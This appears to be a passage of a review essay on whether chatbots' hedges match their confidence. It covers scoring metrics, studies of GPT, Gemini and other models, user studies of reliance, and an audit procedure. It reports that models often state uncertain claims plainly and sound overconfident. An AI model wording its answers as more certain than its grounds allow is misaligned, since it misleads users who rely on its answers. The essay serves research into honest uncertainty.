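| Library | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | No |
| Ruth's birthday | 1 of 20 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Paul's birthday | 0 of 20 | 0.00 | No |

The score doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so the false library answer gets full marks and Ruth's correct birthday gets almost none. Results under the justified-belief norm are similar for these four answers, but they would differ for a popular misconception. A model that repeated the misconception every time would score 1 for stating it plainly, however poor its grounds.

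A model that never hedges can still do well on a simple average of these scores if it is usually confident. If its average confidence is 80%, it scores 0.8. Yona and colleagues therefore give every level of confidence equal weight. On their overall score, called cMFG, a model that never hedges gets about 0.5, and so does one that hedges at random.

Scoring decisiveness by hand would be slow, so researchers use a language model as the judge, and the results depend on its accuracy. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) added hedges to 300 answers and compared the judge's scores with people's ratings of the same hedges. The correlation was 0.67 with their own instructions to the judge, but 0.21 with the instructions from the 2024 study. The low correlation casts doubt on the earlier scores for hedged answers, though not on the finding that models rarely hedged. Gani and colleagues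 (2026) reported a correlation of 0.88 for short answers with a newer judge.

### What tests of models have found

In the 2024 study, five models from Google and OpenAI answered two sets of factual questions. Without instructions to express doubt, none of them hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the researchers told them to hedge uncertain answers, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one set, but most scores stayed below 0.6. The models hedged some high-confidence answers and stated some low-confidence ones plainly.

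Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared wording with accuracy rather than with the models' confidence. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any sign of certainty or doubt. Across prompts that asked for reasoning or for a sign of confidence, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Answers with phrases such as "I'm confident" were wrong 47% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were wrong 68% of the time. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but answers that expressed certainty were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

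The *MetaFaith* study tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science. The models' average scores for matching their wording to their confidence ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to express doubt, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions. The study's own prompts, which told models to reflect on their confidence, improved scores by up to 61%.

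Newer models still had trouble with these prompts. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It uses a revised version of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. These scores are harder to interpret because a model that never hedges no longer gets 0.5. If its confidence always lay between 50% and 100%, it would get about 0.75 by stating everything plainly. A score of 0.70 may therefore have little to do with good hedging.

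Training worked much better than prompting. Liu and colleagues trained four small open models to write a percentage after each sentence, and rewarded them when the percentage matched the confidence estimated from repeated answers. The reward for a good match was larger if the model had also predicted how well it would do. Another model then turned the percentages into words. With hedges in words, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3 8B, the two largest of the four models.

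These two small models hedge better than the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they answered only 41% and 57% of the questions correctly, compared with its 78%. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy may still express that confidence poorly in words. In the *MetaFaith* study, two leading methods for improving calibration cut faithfulness scores from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29. A developer who recalibrates a system should therefore test its wording again.

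It is less clear whether reasoning helps. Gani and colleagues found that training models to reason did not by itself improve faithfulness, and that prompts designed for ordinary models mostly failed to help. But *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better. These findings could both be right, since Gani and colleagues scored the wording of the models' reasoning, and a model might write confidently while it reasons but still hedge its final answer well.

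### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

If a model used "perhaps" differently from most people but always for the same level of confidence, users could learn what it meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They calculated a model's average confidence when it used each hedge, then tested how well that average predicted its confidence on other questions.

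For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 11 percentage points on questions from the same set and 26 points on questions from a different set. A user who had learned how much confidence "probably" indicated in GPT-5's answers about history could be badly misled by the same word in its answers about mathematics. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 8 and 12 points, but its confidence differed little from one hedge to another, which would make the predictions easier and the hedges less informative.

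Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across question sets largely because the researchers included plain answers in the ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order every time, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 with plain answers included and 0.27 without them. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Users can therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses. A developer could limit a system to a few hedges and test what each one means in each subject.

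In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A worried parent might therefore learn less about a medicine's risks than a calm one, even though the evidence is the same.

### The effect of preference training

*The Polite Liar* claimed that chatbots learn to sound sure because human raters mark down answers that admit doubt, but it offered no experimental evidence. Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence from models at several stages of training and from the human ratings used in post-training. They found that raters were biased against texts that expressed uncertainty, and they conclude that training on human feedback is a key cause of overconfident wording.

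Ratings alone can't always show why a rater preferred an answer, because a hedged answer may also be vaguer or less complete than the alternative.

The *MetaFaith* results don't show that preference training makes a model's wording match its confidence less well. Liu and colleagues tested Tulu 3 8B after training on sample answers, again after preference training, and again after further reinforcement learning. It scored 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38 without an instruction to express doubt, and 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55 with the best instructions. But most models in the study stated nearly everything without hedging unless told otherwise. If Tulu already did so before preference training, there was little hedging left to remove. Two base models also scored slightly lower than their post-trained versions, so human feedback can't be the only reason that models fail to hedge.

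### What a faithful hedge leaves out

Yona, Geva and Matias think faithful wording is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors. To hedge faithfully, a model only has to recognise when it would give a different answer if asked again, but eliminating errors would require it to recognise which of its answers are false, and its confidence does not reliably indicate that.

They measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This figure would be 100% for a perfect signal and 50% for a useless one. In the studies they review, it is usually between 70% and 85% for factual questions. They then simulate a calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a figure of 71%. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers.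 If it started with 1,000 answers, it would keep about 360 of the 750 right ones.

Hedging would let the model also give users the other 390, as answers to check. Yona and colleagues propose that an error with a suitable hedge shouldn't count as a hallucination. They accept that faithful wording doesn't help when a model is confident and wrong, as with the library's closing time. Their proposal also assumes that readers will notice the hedge and treat the answer as a possibility.

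### What readers conclude from an answer

Steyvers and colleagues tested what people infer from a model's wording. Participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's own confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how much doubt they expressed.

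People overestimated the accuracy of the default answers. They also trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, even though the extra length didn't improve accuracy. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates came closer to that confidence, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers had chosen questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. People who assumed that models are usually right would overestimate accuracy more on these questions than on easier ones. The choice of questions explains the effect of length less easily. That effect suggests that a hedge at the start of a long answer influences readers less because of all the text that follows.

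Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people about difficult trivia, such as the capital of Palau. An imaginary assistant called Marvin began to answer each question, but participants saw only the opening words, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. Nearly 90% relied on him when he expressed certainty, as in "I'm certain", and nearly 90% also did so when he gave a plain answer. When he expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look up the answer. This supports the view that giving a plain answer amounts to vouching for it.

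Few people in this experiment ignored clear expressions of doubt. Yona, Aharoni and Geva also cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that hedges in ordinary language can make people rely less on a chatbot's wrong answers. But in the experiment with Marvin, participants got almost no information from its opening words besides the expression of doubt, and they could look up an answer without effort. People who see a full answer and have little time might rely on it more.

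Zhou and colleagues then had new groups of 25 play 50 rounds each, with feedback. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. For one group, Marvin sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. This group's scores stayed lower in the later rounds, although his wording was reliable by then. Users may therefore keep misjudging a system's answers for some time after a developer fixes its overconfident wording.

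### How readers differ over "likely"

Readers who notice the word "likely" may still act on it differently, because they have different probabilities in mind or need different levels of certainty before they act. Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider surveyed people about the probabilities they attach to such phrases. When Yona and colleagues checked their judge against this survey, they plotted a range of human responses for each phrase, but the judge gives each answer a single score. Suppose half of readers take "likely" to mean 60% and the other half 90%. A judge that scores the word at 75% will give full marks to a system that uses it when its confidence is 75%, although half of readers will trust these claims too little and the other half too much.

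Liu and Cohan point out that differences in language and culture add to the problem. Percentages avoid disagreement over what words mean, but Zhou and colleagues note that users find numerical confidence hard to interpret. A chatbot can use both, as in "likely (about 75%)", if tests support the figure.

People can find a hedge natural and still infer the wrong probability from it. In the 2026 training study, human judges nearly always preferred the trained models' hedges to those from an older method, finding them more natural and helpful, but this preference doesn't show that they understood the hedges.

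### Ignored hedges and needless doubt

The chatbot's "probably 1648" matched its confidence, but the librarian ignored the "probably" and printed "Signed in 1648" on a display. Suppose the chatbot had followed the date with three fluent paragraphs about the negotiations, making the date look better supported than it was. The chatbot could have left those paragraphs out or repeated at the end that the date was uncertain.

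The opposite failure is a hedge that makes people distrust an answer they should trust. In one version of the game, Marvin sometimes expressed doubt about correct answers, as in "I'm not certain, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila." Judging by the first experiment, about 90% of people would look this up. If a system is confident and usually right about capitals, the hedge wastes their time. But if it has only 40% confidence in Port Vila, the hedge matches its confidence and checking is sensible, even though the answer is right. Lower trust in a correct answer is therefore a fault only when the system had enough support to speak more firmly.

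### Auditing a system

A developer or outside tester can check a system in four steps.

1. Sample claims. The tester collects real questions from each subject the system covers, and divides the responses into separate claims. She includes plain claims as well as hedged ones, since a missing hedge can't appear in a sample of hedges. The sample determines which kinds of claim the results apply to. Good results on treaty dates, for example, are no evidence that the system is entitled to state bus times.

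2. Score the wording. She asks each question again about 20 times to estimate confidence, and uses a judge that she has checked against human ratings to score decisiveness. This can show that the system has stated a guess as a fact, as with Paul Amsel's birthday. It can't show that a consistent answer has good support, because a system can repeat a misconception or an outdated web page every time.

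3. Compare with accuracy. She checks the claims against reliable sources and counts how many are right for each subject and each hedge. This can show that a kind of answer is reliable enough for a justified-belief norm that requires reliability. It can't show that the system knows any particular answer. For that she would also have to test what the answer depends on, for instance by altering the source.

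4. Test readers. She shows people full answers to questions they can't answer themselves, and asks how likely each claim is to be true and whether they would check it. Some people see the plain version and others the hedged one. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) offers a way to prepare such material, by having a model write 50 versions of the same answer, from high confidence to a refusal. The test can show that an answer conveys more support than the system has. It can't provide the missing support, since Paul's birthday would still be a guess if every reader believed it.

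The developer can also use the results to decide what to fix. Suppose the system's average confidence in the claims it marks "probably" is 60%, and 60% of them are right, but readers think they are 80% likely to be true. The system's confidence is accurate, so the developer should choose a weaker phrase or state the percentage. If confidence and readers' estimates are both 80% but only 60% of the claims are right, readers have understood the system correctly and the system is overconfident. The developer then has to correct the confidence before changing the wording.
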